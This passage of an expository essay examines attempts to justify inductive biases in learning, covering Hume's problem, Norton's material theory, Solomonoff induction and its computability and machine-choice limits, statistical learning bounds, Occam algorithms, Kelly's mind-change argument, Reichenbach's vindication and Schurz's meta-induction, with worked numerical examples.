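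Entrenchment describes a bias better than it justifies one. It identifies the bias a community already has, and probably predicts quite well which generalisations its members will accept.

### Reliability without proof

Henderson describes a defence of induction by James Van Cleve and David Papineau, who deny that the circle in Hume's argument is vicious. They reject premise 6 for one kind of circular argument. An example is the argument that most inductive inferences have succeeded, so most inductive inferences succeed. Its conclusion is not among its premises, and it is circular only because it uses the rule whose reliability it supports. Externalists about justification hold that a reliable method can justify a belief even if the believer can't prove that the method is reliable. On this view, if induction is reliable, a person can learn this from its track record.

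Deduction is in a similar position, which helps the case for justifying a bias by its past success. Nobody can justify a basic rule of inference to someone who refuses to use it. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts $p$ and that $p$ implies $q$, but refuses to conclude $q$. Achilles gets him to accept the rule of inference as an extra premise, and the tortoise still won't draw the conclusion.

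The standard objection is that a bad rule can pass the same test. Counterinduction, the rule of expecting the opposite of what has usually happened, has a terrible record, but by its own standard that is a reason to expect success. Papineau accepts this and replies that his argument is "not supposed to do very much". It can't persuade a sceptic or a counterinductivist, but it lets people who already trust induction check that their beliefs are consistent. The check has some value because they could fail it, since if induction had mostly failed, they would have had a reason to give it up.

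A more serious limit of externalism, for someone who has to choose a bias, is that it gives them no way to find out which bias is reliable. People who go by green know what colour the next emerald will be if going by green is reliable, and the same holds for people who go by grue. Both communities can say this before $t$, when their records are identical.

### Local facts instead of a general rule

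Norton (2014), in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, rejects premise 2. He argues that no single principle justifies all inductive inferences, and that each relies on particular facts about its subject. For example, chemists who find that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C conclude that all bismuth does. This inference relies on the fact that samples of the same element generally agree in such properties. It still carries some risk, because some elements come in several forms with different melting points. No similar fact holds for birthdays and being under 40.

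This account is not circular, because the fact about elements is different from the conclusion about bismuth. But someone still has to know that fact, presumably through further inductions that rely on further facts. Elliott Sober, Samir Okasha, John Worrall and Thomas Kelly have raised this objection. Kelly asks us to imagine everything a person knows just before they gain their first piece of inductive knowledge. They know only their observations and what follows from them by deduction, and none of this is general enough to justify a first induction.

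In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton grants that there is something like a regress and that it needs an answer. His 2014 paper gives two. The first is that the moment of the first induction is a fable about distant ancestors, and that an externalist could credit evolution with the first general facts, since babies already like sweet things and avoid heights. The second is that support need not always run upwards from observations to theories. Astronomers fit an ellipse to the observed positions of Venus because Newton's law of gravity entails elliptical orbits, and Newton could infer the law from planets retracing nearly the same path on each orbit. Norton compares mature science to an arch whose stones hold one another up, with provisional hypotheses as the scaffolding that supports them until the arch is complete.

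However, Norton accepts that rival systems of belief can each support themselves, as when conspiracy theorists treat the absence of evidence as proof of a cover-up. He answers that at most one of two conflicting systems relies on true facts, and that when rivals compete over the same subject, one typically prevails. The second claim may be true, but it is a generalisation from past contests, so it can't reassure someone who doubts such generalisations.

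Norton's account is more useful as advice about track records. Someone who knows which fact made a bias work can check whether that fact holds for a new problem, instead of judging by overall resemblance. For example, convolution suits photographs partly because an object can appear anywhere in the frame. The columns of a table (age, income, postcode) have no such property, so convolution's long record of success on photographs is no reason to slide one filter across them. But the relevant facts are mostly unknown for the biases that language models acquire in pretraining.

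### What a track record can supply

A developer with two candidate biases wants a reason to prefer one of them. Past results can provide it, as long as the developer already has some view about how problems are related. In the case with four functions, suppose the developer gives a weight of 1% to the hypothesis that every problem in the series has the same function, and 99% to the hypothesis that each problem's function is a fresh random draw. After ten copying problems, the ratio of the two weights is

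$$\frac{P(\text{same}\mid D)}{P(\text{fresh}\mid D)} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\cdot\frac{1/4}{(1/4)^{10}} \approx 2{,}650$$

so the developer should be almost certain that the eleventh problem will be copying too. The starting weight on "same" can be very small, but it can't be zero. The uniform count behind meta-no-free-lunch is the case where it is zero.

A rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814 makes a similar assumption. If a bias succeeded on $s$ of $N$ past problems, the rule gives the probability of success on the next one as

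$$\frac{s+1}{N+2}$$

With 90 successes out of 100, the rule gives 91/102, or about 89%. It assumes that every long-run success rate is equally likely beforehand and that each problem is an independent draw from the same urn. If every sequence of successes and failures were equally likely instead, the probability of success on the next problem would be 50% whatever the record. Treating the new problem as one more draw from the urn repeats the second step of the everyday argument, the judgement that the new problem is like the old ones.

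Hume's argument concerns a different demand, for a justification that starts from no assumptions, and no track record can meet it. Suppose the developer had also given a weight of 1% to the hypothesis that ten problems share a function and all later ones have its opposite. After ten copying problems, this hypothesis is exactly as probable as "same", but it predicts flipping on the next problem. Only different starting weights could have made one more probable than the other. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) holds that a universal learning algorithm is impossible, but that learning becomes possible given strong enough presuppositions.

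The philosopher P. F. Strawson thought it made no sense to demand a general justification of induction. According to Henderson, he compared it to asking whether a country's legal system as a whole is legal. People can ask whether a particular inference meets the usual inductive standards, such as having many positive instances in varied conditions, but there are no further standards for judging those standards. He may be right about the demand, but the examined emeralds meet the usual standards for both "grue" and "green", so even someone who dismisses Hume's problem needs to explain where the starting weights should come from.

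## Solomonoff induction as a justification from computation

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed treating every computer program as a possible predictor and giving short programs more starting weight than long ones. Supporters of this method, now called Solomonoff induction, claim that it can justify a bias without any track record, because a theorem limits how far any rival program can outperform the method.

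### Building the predictor

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of zeros and ones by giving a probability to each possible next bit. Text, images and the colours of emeralds can all be written as such sequences. The method has four steps.

1. Choose a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program written for any other computer once it has a suitable interpreter. Each program $i$ for this machine counts as a predictor, and $\mu_i(x)$ is the probability it gives to the sequence $x$.
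2. Give a program of length $\ell_i$ bits the weight $w(i) = 2^{-\ell_i}$, which is the chance of typing it by flipping a coin for each bit. These weights add up to at most 1, as long as no program is the beginning of another.
3. Mix the programs' probabilities:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$$

4. After seeing $x$, give the next bit $b$ the probability $\xi(xb)/\xi(x)$. This is Bayes' rule again, since each new bit multiplies a program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that bit.

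Suppose 1 stands for a green emerald and 0 for a blue one, and consider just three programs, with invented lengths.

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Weight × probability of ten greens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always green | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Ten greens, then always blue | 9 bits | 1/512 | 1/512 |
| Fair coin | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1/4096 |

After ten green emeralds, the three weights are in the ratio 512:8:1, so the mixture gives a probability of about 98% that the next emerald is green. The middle program is a version of grue. It fits the data as well as "always green" does, and has less weight only because it is longer.

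### The regret bound

The theorem defines loss as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. A bit given a probability of 50% adds one bit of loss, and one given a probability of 25% adds two. The probabilities of successive bits multiply, so their losses add, and the total loss of program $i$ on $x$ is $-\log_2 \mu_i(x)$.

The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it can't be smaller than any one of them. Hence $\xi(x) \ge w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$, and the regret against program $i$ is

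$$-\log_2 \xi(x) - \big(-\log_2 \mu_i(x)\big) = \log_2\frac{\mu_i(x)}{\xi(x)} \le -\log_2 w(i) = \ell_i$$

This holds for every sequence $x$, with no assumption about where it came from. In the emerald example, "always green" has a loss of zero on the ten emeralds, and the mixture has a loss of about 2.97 bits, just under the limit of 3 bits.

A rival predictor with a 100-bit program can therefore lose at most 100 fewer bits in total than the mixture. Over a million predictions, that is an average of at most 0.0001 bits each. But the bound is uninformative on a 50-bit sequence. A predictor that always assigns 50% to each outcome loses exactly 50 bits, and no rival can lose less than zero, so its regret is at most 50 bits even though it learns nothing.

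The bound also limits mistakes. If the 100-bit program predicts perfectly, the mixture can give the correct bit a probability of 50% or less at most 100 times, since each such mistake adds at least one bit to its log loss. But the bound doesn't determine when these mistakes happen, so the next prediction could be one of them.

The case for treating this as a justification goes as follows.

1. Any method of prediction that a person or machine can follow is a program.
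2. Whatever the data, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any given program by at most a fixed number of bits.
3. So if any usable method predicts well in the long run, the mixture does too.

This argument doesn't presuppose Hume's uniformity principle. If nature has no regularities, the mixture will fail, but so will every other method. Tom Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* compares the argument to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which tried to show that induction succeeds whenever success is possible.

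### Putnam's diagonal argument

The first step of this argument creates a problem because no one can follow the mixture as a method. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the relevant proof in 1963, as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction.

For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a second program that runs the predictor and, at each step, outputs a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of 50% or less. On the resulting sequence, the predictor loses at least one bit per step. The second program can predict its own output perfectly and loses nothing, so the first predictor's regret grows without limit.

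Since the mixture's regret against every program is limited, no computer can run the mixture. Doing so would require knowing whether each program will ever produce another bit, and no program can work that out in every case. Adding the second program to an ordinary, computable mixture doesn't help, because the result is a new computable predictor that the same construction defeats. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the program that defeats a predictor takes only about as long to run as the predictor does.

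### Settling for less than computability

Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's idea rigorous around 1970, used a weaker requirement. In his version, a program may stop producing output, so the probabilities of the two possible next bits can add up to less than 1. The probability of a sequence needs only to be semi-computable, meaning that a computer can produce rising estimates that approach the true value, though there may be no way to compute how close they are. This wider class contains its own universal mixture, so Putnam's argument no longer rules that mixture out.

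But a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, $\xi(xb)/\xi(x)$. As the estimates of both rise, the estimate of their ratio can rise or fall. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the predictions are not semi-computable.

1. Suppose a computer could produce rising estimates of the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. Write a sequence of ones, computing estimates along the way, until one of them passes 50%. This must happen eventually, because the mixture learns every computable sequence, including an endless row of ones.
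3. The estimates never fall, so the true probability is also above 50%. Write a 0 at that point.
4. Go back to writing ones until it happens again, and repeat this forever.

A program can carry out these steps, so the mixture should learn the sequence. But every time a 0 appears, the mixture has given 1 a probability above 50%, which contradicts this. Allowing even less computable predictors doesn't help, because versions of these two proofs apply at every further level.

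Anyone who wants to use the mixture has to stop at some point and act on the current estimate. If they follow a computable rule for when to stop, the procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. That seems right if a method has to be something one can carry out, though the mixture could still serve as an ideal.

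### The choice of machine

Even as an ideal, the mixture depends on the choice of universal machine. One machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so changing machines lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most the length of the interpreter. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) describes Solomonoff's priors as differing only by a multiplicative constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

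For example, we can build a machine that favours grue. If the first bit of a program is 0, the new machine outputs ten greens and then blues forever. If the first bit is 1, it runs the rest of the program on the original machine. The new machine is still universal because it can run every old program with one extra bit added at the start. But grue now has a one-bit program, while "always green" needs four bits. After ten green emeralds, the mixture of the same three predictors gives a probability of about 11% that the next is green, compared with 98% before. We could make this probability arbitrarily low by lengthening the old programs further.

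If the eleventh emerald is green, it rules out the grue program and the two mixtures agree again. But a third machine could give a high prior probability to a switch after eleven emeralds, and a fourth to a switch after a million. Whatever the data so far, some universal machine assigns a high probability to the next emerald being blue. Goodman's problem of justifying green over grue therefore recurs as the problem of justifying the choice of machine.

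*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that requiring a natural machine, for instance one that needs only a short interpreter on some reference machine, just moves the choice to the reference machine. The choice of machine also matters more for an agent than for a predictor. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions using a universal prior. A predictor sees the correct answer after every bit, which limits the extra loss from a bad prior. An agent may never try the actions that would correct its prior, so it can keep its bias indefinitely.

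### What does the work in the proof

Sterkenburg argues that simplicity plays no part in the guarantee for Solomonoff induction, so the guarantee does not show why people should prefer simple hypotheses, even though the method is usually described as making Occam's razor precise. The proof of the regret bound needs only the inequality $\xi(x) \ge w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$, known as dominance, with a weight above zero for every program. The same proof would work with positive weights assigned at random, though the constants would differ.

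Long programs must get little weight, but only in a weak sense. Infinitely many weights can add up to 1 only if all but finitely many of them are tiny, and only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length. This doesn't restrict the order of any finite set of programs, so it is no reason to give more weight to a 3-bit program than to a 9-bit one.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used this freedom in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They needed random programs with interesting output, but drawing each instruction with equal probability produced few of them. A different distribution raised the yield by a factor of 137. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a prior based on such a distribution is still universal and is the ordinary Solomonoff prior of some other machine.

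### Accessibility instead of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning. Any prior can be described as a simplicity bias, since one can always invent a code that gives short names to whatever the prior favours. They propose favouring accessible information instead. Information is accessible to someone if they can obtain it using a short string. A person who knows where to find the play can get all of *Hamlet* from the words "Text of Hamlet", while someone without a library or an internet connection would need the full text.

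They use the term "information vantage point" for everything a reasoner can already draw on. Formally, this is a universal machine $U$ together with an oracle $q$, an infinitely long string that programs can consult. The oracle might hold a snapshot of the World Wide Web. A short program could then download a language, a code library and a dataset, and combine them into a modern predictor. Solomonoff's mixture relative to the oracle, $M^q(x)$, is the probability that a random program with access to $q$ produces output that starts with $x$.

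The idea applies to the identity function and the cubic that fit the same three examples in the no-free-lunch discussion. People can easily write a program that settles on the identity function after the first example, but they can't single out the cubic before seeing all three unless they put equivalent information into the program by hand.

The new regret theorem compares $M^q$ with a rival whose code is $p$. If $L$ is total log loss, then

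$$L(M^q,x) - L(\mu_p,x) \le MI^q(p:x) + c, \qquad MI^q(p:x) = \log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}$$

Here $M^{p,q}$ is the universal predictor with access to both $p$ and $q$, and $c$ depends only on $U$. The quantity $MI^q(p:x)$ is the number of bits by which access to the rival's code would reduce the universal predictor's loss on the data. It measures how much information about the answers the code already contains, beyond what is in $q$.

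The proof starts with a universal predictor that is given $p$. It can run the rival, so its loss is at most a constant higher than the rival's. Giving it $q$ as well raises its loss by at most another constant, because it can ignore $q$. The rival's advantage over $M^q$ is therefore at most what $M^q$ would gain from also being given $p$, plus a constant.

The new bound improves on the older one when a rival's code is long but irrelevant to the data. If a rival uses a billion irrelevant random bits, the older bound allows it an advantage of about a billion bits, while the new one allows it very little. A rival that contains the results of next year's football matches could still predict them much better, but nobody can write that program before the matches are played.

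A second theorem generalises this last point. If an $r$-bit design program with access to $q$ and to random numbers writes a predictor, the expected value of $MI^q(p:x)$ is at most $r$ plus a constant. The value could still exceed this limit by luck, but the theorem implies that the chance of exceeding it by 10 bits is less than one in a thousand.

The theorems apply only to log loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving intermediate probabilities. If the loss is the number of wrong guesses, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which $M^q$ gets every bit wrong, while at least one of "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that such a sequence is unlikely to arise naturally because no computer can generate it.

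### Does accessibility justify a bias?

Solomonoff induction with an oracle still depends on the choice of machine. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that if the reasoner's information is finite, one can build it into the machine, and oracle Solomonoff induction is then ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different machine. They also give a reason to choose one machine over another, which is that it represents the information the reasoner has.

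People with opposite biases can both appeal to that reason. One community's books and software might use "green", and another's might use "grue". Each community then has an oracle in which its own word is easier to reach. The theorem holds for both communities, and before time $t$ it gives neither a reason to switch. After $t$, the one with the wrong bias will lose only a limited number of extra bits, since either community can define the other's word in a sentence. But even with a regret of only 3 bits, a community could have given a probability of one in eight to the next emerald's actual colour.

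The reasoner's information also doesn't determine how the reasoner should use it. Suppose the history is a long run of zeros and the question is whether the next bit will be 1. If the reasoner treats the history as earlier data in the same sequence, the probability it assigns to a 1 falls towards zero as the run gets longer. If it puts the history into the oracle and starts a new sequence, that probability never falls below some fixed positive level. The first approach is optimal for total loss over a lifetime, and the second for loss on the new episode. Choosing between them means deciding whether the new problem continues the old ones, which is the same judgement of similarity that an appeal to track record requires.

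So the reply mostly redescribes the bias that the reasoner already has. Ebtekar and colleagues say they can't be sure $M^q$ will predict accurately. They justify only a comparative claim, that no method the reasoner could have come up with would have done much better over a long sequence. This claim is useful because it addresses the worry that the reasoner has missed a cleverer method. It is also consistent with the meta-no-free-lunch result, since it makes no claim about what the next problem will be.

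But even the comparative claim applies to an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that we needn't mind doing worse than methods we could never use, but we could never use $M^q$ either. A real learner has to be a computable approximation, and the theorem doesn't show that any particular approximation does well.

### Do neural networks approximate the ideal?

If trained networks came close to Solomonoff induction, the theorems might help explain the networks' success. The best experimental evidence comes from Grau-Moya and colleagues, who trained networks to predict the output of randomly generated programs. They limited the programs' length and running time so that a computer could produce the data. In theory, a network trained this way learns to predict like a Bayesian mixture over the programs. The proof assumes that the network can represent the mixture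 and that training finds it, which the researchers call unrealistic.

They also trained networks on simpler data, in which the probability of the next symbol depends on a varying number of recent symbols. The best possible predictor for this data is known, and the largest transformers and LSTMs matched it on sequences of 256 symbols. On program-generated data, larger networks did better, and large transformers transferred what they had learned to other tasks. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that the transformers did worse on sequence lengths outside their training range, which later work attributes to how they encode position.

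These experiments show that a network can learn a broad prior when researchers put that prior into its training data. They don't show how close any network is to the Solomonoff mixture, because nobody can compute the mixture. They also provide little evidence about language models trained on ordinary text. Ebtekar and colleagues also note that even perfect training data don't constrain what a network does on sequences it hasn't seen. Some of its success on new sequences must therefore come from a bias it had before training.

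Much of the other evidence is closer to analogy. One argument is that predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, and Solomonoff induction favours short descriptions. But every predictor with a log loss, however bad, corresponds to a compressor. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* also cites a finding by Wan and Mei that fine-tuning improves a transformer more when it uses examples the model had predicted badly. They take this as a sign of Bayesian updating. It is weak support for Solomonoff's prior in particular, since badly predicted examples tend to produce larger gradients whatever prior the network resembles.

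The simplicity bias that Mingard and colleagues measured in small networks is evidence about those networks, but Sterkenburg objects to treating it as a stand-in for a universal prior. Mingard and colleagues measured simplicity with one compression algorithm, so they found one particular inductive bias, and the useful next question is which data it suits. Sterkenburg also notes that, for any computable method, one can construct a universal machine on which that method counts as a finite approximation to Solomonoff induction. The claim that networks approximate Solomonoff induction therefore has no content until someone specifies the machine and how close the approximation is.

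Networks have trouble with parity even though it has a short program on an ordinary machine, which counts against the claim. Proofs that transformers can carry out any computation if they write out intermediate steps don't settle the matter, because they establish what a transformer can represent rather than which programs its training favours.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison between language models and Solomonoff induction. A Shannon compressor relies on how often patterns occur, whereas Solomonoff induction can also use a short program that generates the data, even when the data look statistically random, as the digits of π do. A test to distinguish the two accounts would need new sequences of this kind, which a model could not have memorised.

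Even a close approximation might not inherit the guarantee. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most $\eta$ bits above that of the ideal mixture. For an environment (a source of sequences) with prior weight $w$, they measure the total squared error of its predictions. Apart from constant factors, the limits are

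$$\text{ideal mixture: } \log\frac{1}{w}, \qquad \text{approximation: } \log\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}$$

With $w = 2^{-20}$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the first limit is 20 and the second is about 1,070. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order can occur in infinitely many environments.

In their construction, a network copies the mixture exactly, except after one opening to which the mixture assigns a probability of one in a million. After that opening, the network gives 0 and 1 a probability of 50% each for the next 1,000 steps. This adds at most 0.001 bits to its expected training loss, which is too little to notice. But in an environment that always begins with that opening, all 1,000 predictions are no better than coin flips.

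The extra error, averaged over environments according to the prior, is only of order $\eta$. A model can therefore do very well on a broad benchmark and still fail in a rare environment. Li and Teng also show that if the mix of environments changes after training, but no environment becomes more than $C$ times as common, the extra error is at most of order $\log C + C\eta$. They see this as a reason to add training data for tasks that matter but seldom come up. The universal prior doesn't determine which tasks matter, so someone has to choose them.

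## Justifications relative to assumptions, goals and rival methods

Solomonoff's mixture cannot be computed, and even as an ideal it depends on the choice of universal machine. Less ambitious arguments justify a learner relative to something its user already has, such as a set of assumptions, a goal or a list of rival methods.

### Relative to a model

The no-free-lunch theorem treats a learner as a function from data to predictions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms need a second input, which they call a model. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), for example, searches a hypothesis class that the user provides and picks the function with the fewest training errors. Bayes' rule likewise needs a prior.

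1. ERM doesn't favour any hypothesis class. The user supplies the class, and with it the inductive bias.
2. If the training examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same source, and there are enough examples for the size of the class, ERM finds a function nearly as accurate as the best one in it.
3. So anyone with good reason to think that their class contains an accurate function has good reason to use ERM with it.

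With 1,024 functions and 1,000 examples, ERM's error rate is on average at most 6 percentage points above that of the best function. The opposite method, which picks the function with the most training errors, has an error rate equally close to that of the worst function. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore reject the claim that the two methods are equally justified.

They say the same about cross-validation. Suppose someone trains ten learners on 500 examples and keeps the one that does best on another 500. Its error rate will on average be at most 5 points above that of the best of the ten. Someone who instead keeps the one that does worst has a matching guarantee that its error rate will on average be at most 5 points below that of the worst of the ten.

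This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. If all labels are random and there are very many possible inputs, every function in a small class is wrong about half the time, so the best function is hardly better than the worst. The theorem still applies once the user has chosen a class, so ERM with that class will do badly on some targets that ERM with another class would learn.

One objection is that ERM has its own bias whatever the function class, since it assumes that functions that did well on the examples will keep doing well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this assumption is provably right if the examples and the new cases come from the same source, a condition that is part of the problem ERM is meant to solve. But then the user has to justify that condition as well as the class. If every sphere in training was red, a blue sphere comes from a different source, so the guarantee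 doesn't cover it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that asking for reasons behind these assumptions soon leads back to Hume's problem. They claim only that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't make that problem worse. They also note that method and model are hard to separate in deep learning. A developer who fine-tunes a language model never writes down the groupings the model acquired in pretraining, and so can't check whether they would endorse those groupings.

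### Relative to accurate prediction

A theorem about finite hypothesis classes gives a reason to prefer some classes to others. Take a single function, chosen before anyone sees the data. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its error rate on $m$ examples differs from its true error rate by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. For a class of $|H|$ functions, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most $|H|$ times as large. Setting that equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap for every function in the class is at most

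$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With $m = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 0.073 for $2^{10}$ functions and 0.125 for $2^{40}$. If a function gets 10% of the training examples wrong, its true error rate is at most about 17% in the smaller class and 23% in the larger one.

In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg uses guarantees of this kind to argue for simplicity.

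1. The goal is to find a function that makes few errors on new examples.
2. The guarantee of finding nearly the best function in a class is stronger if the class is smaller.
3. So someone with this goal should express their assumptions as the smallest class that those assumptions allow.

The last few words matter because only knowledge of the subject can show whether a small class contains an accurate function.

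For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces $\ln|H|$. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. The family $\sin(\alpha x)$ has only one parameter, but its VC dimension is infinite, because suitable values of $\alpha$ can produce every labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points.

"Simple" here describes a class of functions, not the individual functions in it. Suppose toy blocks come in ten colours and ten shapes. There are $2^{10}$ rules based on colour, since each colour can be labelled stable or not, and $2^{10}$ based on shape, so the bound gives both classes the same gap of 0.073. If each colour always appears with its own shape in training, every colour rule has a matching shape rule with the same training errors. The bound then gives no reason to use colour rather than shape to predict whether the first blue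 sphere is stable.

If the data separate colour from shape, there is little need to choose between them in advance. A class containing both sets of rules has a gap of 0.075. It has 2,046 members, because "all stable" and "none stable" belong to both sets and are counted once.

### Occam algorithms

In 1987, Anselm Blumer and others proved a theorem that seems to justify preferring simple functions themselves. An Occam algorithm finds a function that fits all $m$ training examples and has a description of at most $\ell^c m^\alpha$ bits, where $\ell$ is the length of the target function's description, $c$ is at least 1, and $\alpha$ is at least 0 but below 1. There are fewer than $2^{\ell^c m^\alpha + 1}$ candidate functions, so the logarithm of their number grows more slowly than $m$, and the gap between training and test error shrinks towards zero. An algorithm that compresses the data this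 much will therefore predict well given enough examples.

However, the proof depends only on how many functions there are. Judea Pearl made this point about similar results in 1978, noting that any other set of the same size would have done equally well. In 2020, Daniel Herrmann described an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers the same number of functions, but the most complex ones. He argued that it has the same guarantee, as long as some function on its list is similar enough to the target to fit the data.

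Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that there may be no most complex functions to choose, since descriptions can always be longer. They also point out that an Occam algorithm needs no assumption about similarity. Its length limit is never below $\ell$, so its list always includes the target. Someone who knows nothing about the target can start with the shortest descriptions and raise the limit until the list includes it.

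This is a good reason to search in order of length, but Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that it is no reason to think simpler functions are more likely to be true. They say any other discrete quantity with a lowest value could in principle play the same role. The search order also depends on the choice of language, as it did for Solomonoff's programs.

### Trading fit against simplicity

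Sterkenburg extends his argument to large classes in a second paper with the same main title, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, in a preliminary version dated October 2025. The user divides a large class into subclasses $H_i$ and gives each a weight $w_i$, with weights that add up to at most 1. For finite subclasses, the learner then picks the function with the lowest value of

$$\text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H_i| + \ln\big(2/(w_i\delta)\big)}{2m}}$$

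Suppose a class of $2^{40}$ functions contains a favoured subclass of $2^{10}$, and the subclass and the full class each get a weight of one half. With $m$ and $\delta$ as before, the penalty is 0.075 for functions in the subclass and 0.127 for the rest. A favoured function with a training error of 10% therefore ranks above one outside the subclass with an error of 6%, but below one with an error of 4%.

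1. The user wants accurate predictions, but the class is too large for ERM to give a useful guarantee.
2. Dividing the class and penalising the larger parts gives stronger guarantees for the smaller parts, at little cost to the others.
3. So the user should accept a somewhat worse fit for a simpler subclass.

This can look circular, because the penalty seems to help only if the accurate functions are in the favoured subclass. Norton, for example, holds that appeals to simplicity are a substitute for facts about the subject. Sterkenburg replies that the user can gain more than they risk losing. In the example, the gap falls from 0.125 to 0.075 if the best function is in the favoured subclass, and rises only to 0.127 if it is not.

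The user will also probably find out which case they are in. If the learner picks a favoured function with a high training error, or has to go far beyond the favoured functions to get a good fit, the division was probably a poor one and the user can try another. (They would need new examples, because the guarantee only covers divisions made before seeing the data.)

The reply gives a good reason to divide the class in some way, but it works equally well whether the favoured subclass contains the colour rules or the shape rules. Sterkenburg accepts that the theory gives no grounds for choosing between divisions. He also leaves open what the argument implies for deep networks, which often generalise well without an explicit penalty.

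Strevens (2009), in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, raises the more general problem that guarantees of this kind justify methods rather than the beliefs those methods produce. A passenger boarding a plane wants to know whether the aerodynamic theory behind its design is right, but the guarantee establishes only that a good method produced the theory. Sterkenburg grants that drawing a conclusion about the chosen function from a probability calculated before sampling takes a further step.

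### Relative to the fewest changes of mind

In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, Kelly (2005) considers the goal of finding the true theory instead of making accurate predictions. In his example, a machine emits a finite number of particles at irregular times, and a scientist has to work out how many it will emit in total.

1. To be sure of ending up with the right answer, the scientist must eventually say "two" if two particles have appeared and no more come, and likewise for every other number.
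2. Nature can therefore force anyone with this goal to change their answer at least once per particle, by waiting until they settle on a number and then sending another particle.
3. A scientist who always gives the number seen so far never has to change more often than that. One who says "three" after two particles may have to go back to "two", and then change again when a third appears.
4. So always giving the number seen so far, which is the simplest answer, avoids unnecessary changes of mind.

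Kelly compares this to asking for directions in a small town. A resident can send every lost driver to the same motorway entrance without knowing where they live, and drivers who ignore the advice will have to turn round.

Some philosophers object that changing one's mind is only a practical inconvenience. Kelly replies that they already care about whether a claim is verifiable, meaning that someone can start by answering "no" and reach the truth with at most one change of mind. He argues that if one change matters, two must matter as well. Strevens doubts that the effort of changing one's mind always favours simplicity. Starting with a flexible family of curves and adjusting it might take less work than starting with a simple one and rebuilding everything each time it fails.

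Kelly's argument is more selective than the finite-class bound, but only once someone has fixed the question. If the question is how often emeralds will change colour, the scientist should answer "never" and expect green ones after time $t$. The scientist should also answer "never" if the question is how often emeralds will change between grue and bleen, but that answer means expecting blue ones after $t$. Kelly takes the question as given, so his argument can't settle which of the two predictions to make.

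### Reichenbach's vindication

In the 1930s, Hans Reichenbach defended induction by comparing it with every other method. He considered how to find the long-run frequency of an event, such as rain, and the rule of using the frequency observed so far as the estimate.

1. The frequency either settles towards a limit or doesn't.
2. If it does, the rule's estimates eventually come as close to the limit as one likes.
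3. If it doesn't, there is no limit for any method to find.
4. So the rule succeeds if any method can.

But infinitely many other rules pass the same test. For example, one rule adds $100/n$ to the observed frequency after $n$ observations and caps the total at 1. It always predicts 100% during the first hundred observations, but after a million its prediction differs from the observed frequency by only 0.0001. Kelly says that praising a bias because its effect will eventually disappear is like saying a flat tyre helps you get to work because you can fix it.

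Another objection is that a clairvoyant might predict each day's rain correctly even if the frequency never settled. Reichenbach answered that an inductive reasoner could notice the clairvoyant's success and start trusting them.

### Schurz's meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz turned that answer into a theory, using theorems from machine learning about combining the advice of experts. His meta-inductivist predicts by combining the predictions of other methods according to their track records.

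In each round, $N$ methods announce predictions between 0 and 1, the meta-inductivist makes one too, and then the outcome appears. Let $R_i$ be the meta-inductivist's regret so far against method $i$. If $f_i$ is the method's current prediction, the meta-inductivist predicts

$$p = \frac{\sum_i \max(R_i,0)\,f_i}{\sum_i \max(R_i,0)}$$

The meta-inductivist weights the methods that have done better than it in proportion to their lead, and gives the others no weight. If no method is ahead, it can take a plain average. After $n$ rounds, its regret against each of the $N$ methods is at most $\sqrt{nN}$. The proof requires that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that the loss of an average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses.

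1. Let $r_i$ be the change in $R_i$ in one round. Because $p$ is a weighted average, $\sum_i \max(R_i,0)\,r_i$ can't be above zero.
2. The sum of the squares of all positive regrets therefore grows by at most $\sum_i r_i^2$ in that round, which is at most $N$.
3. After $n$ rounds that sum is at most $nN$, so no single regret exceeds $\sqrt{nN}$.

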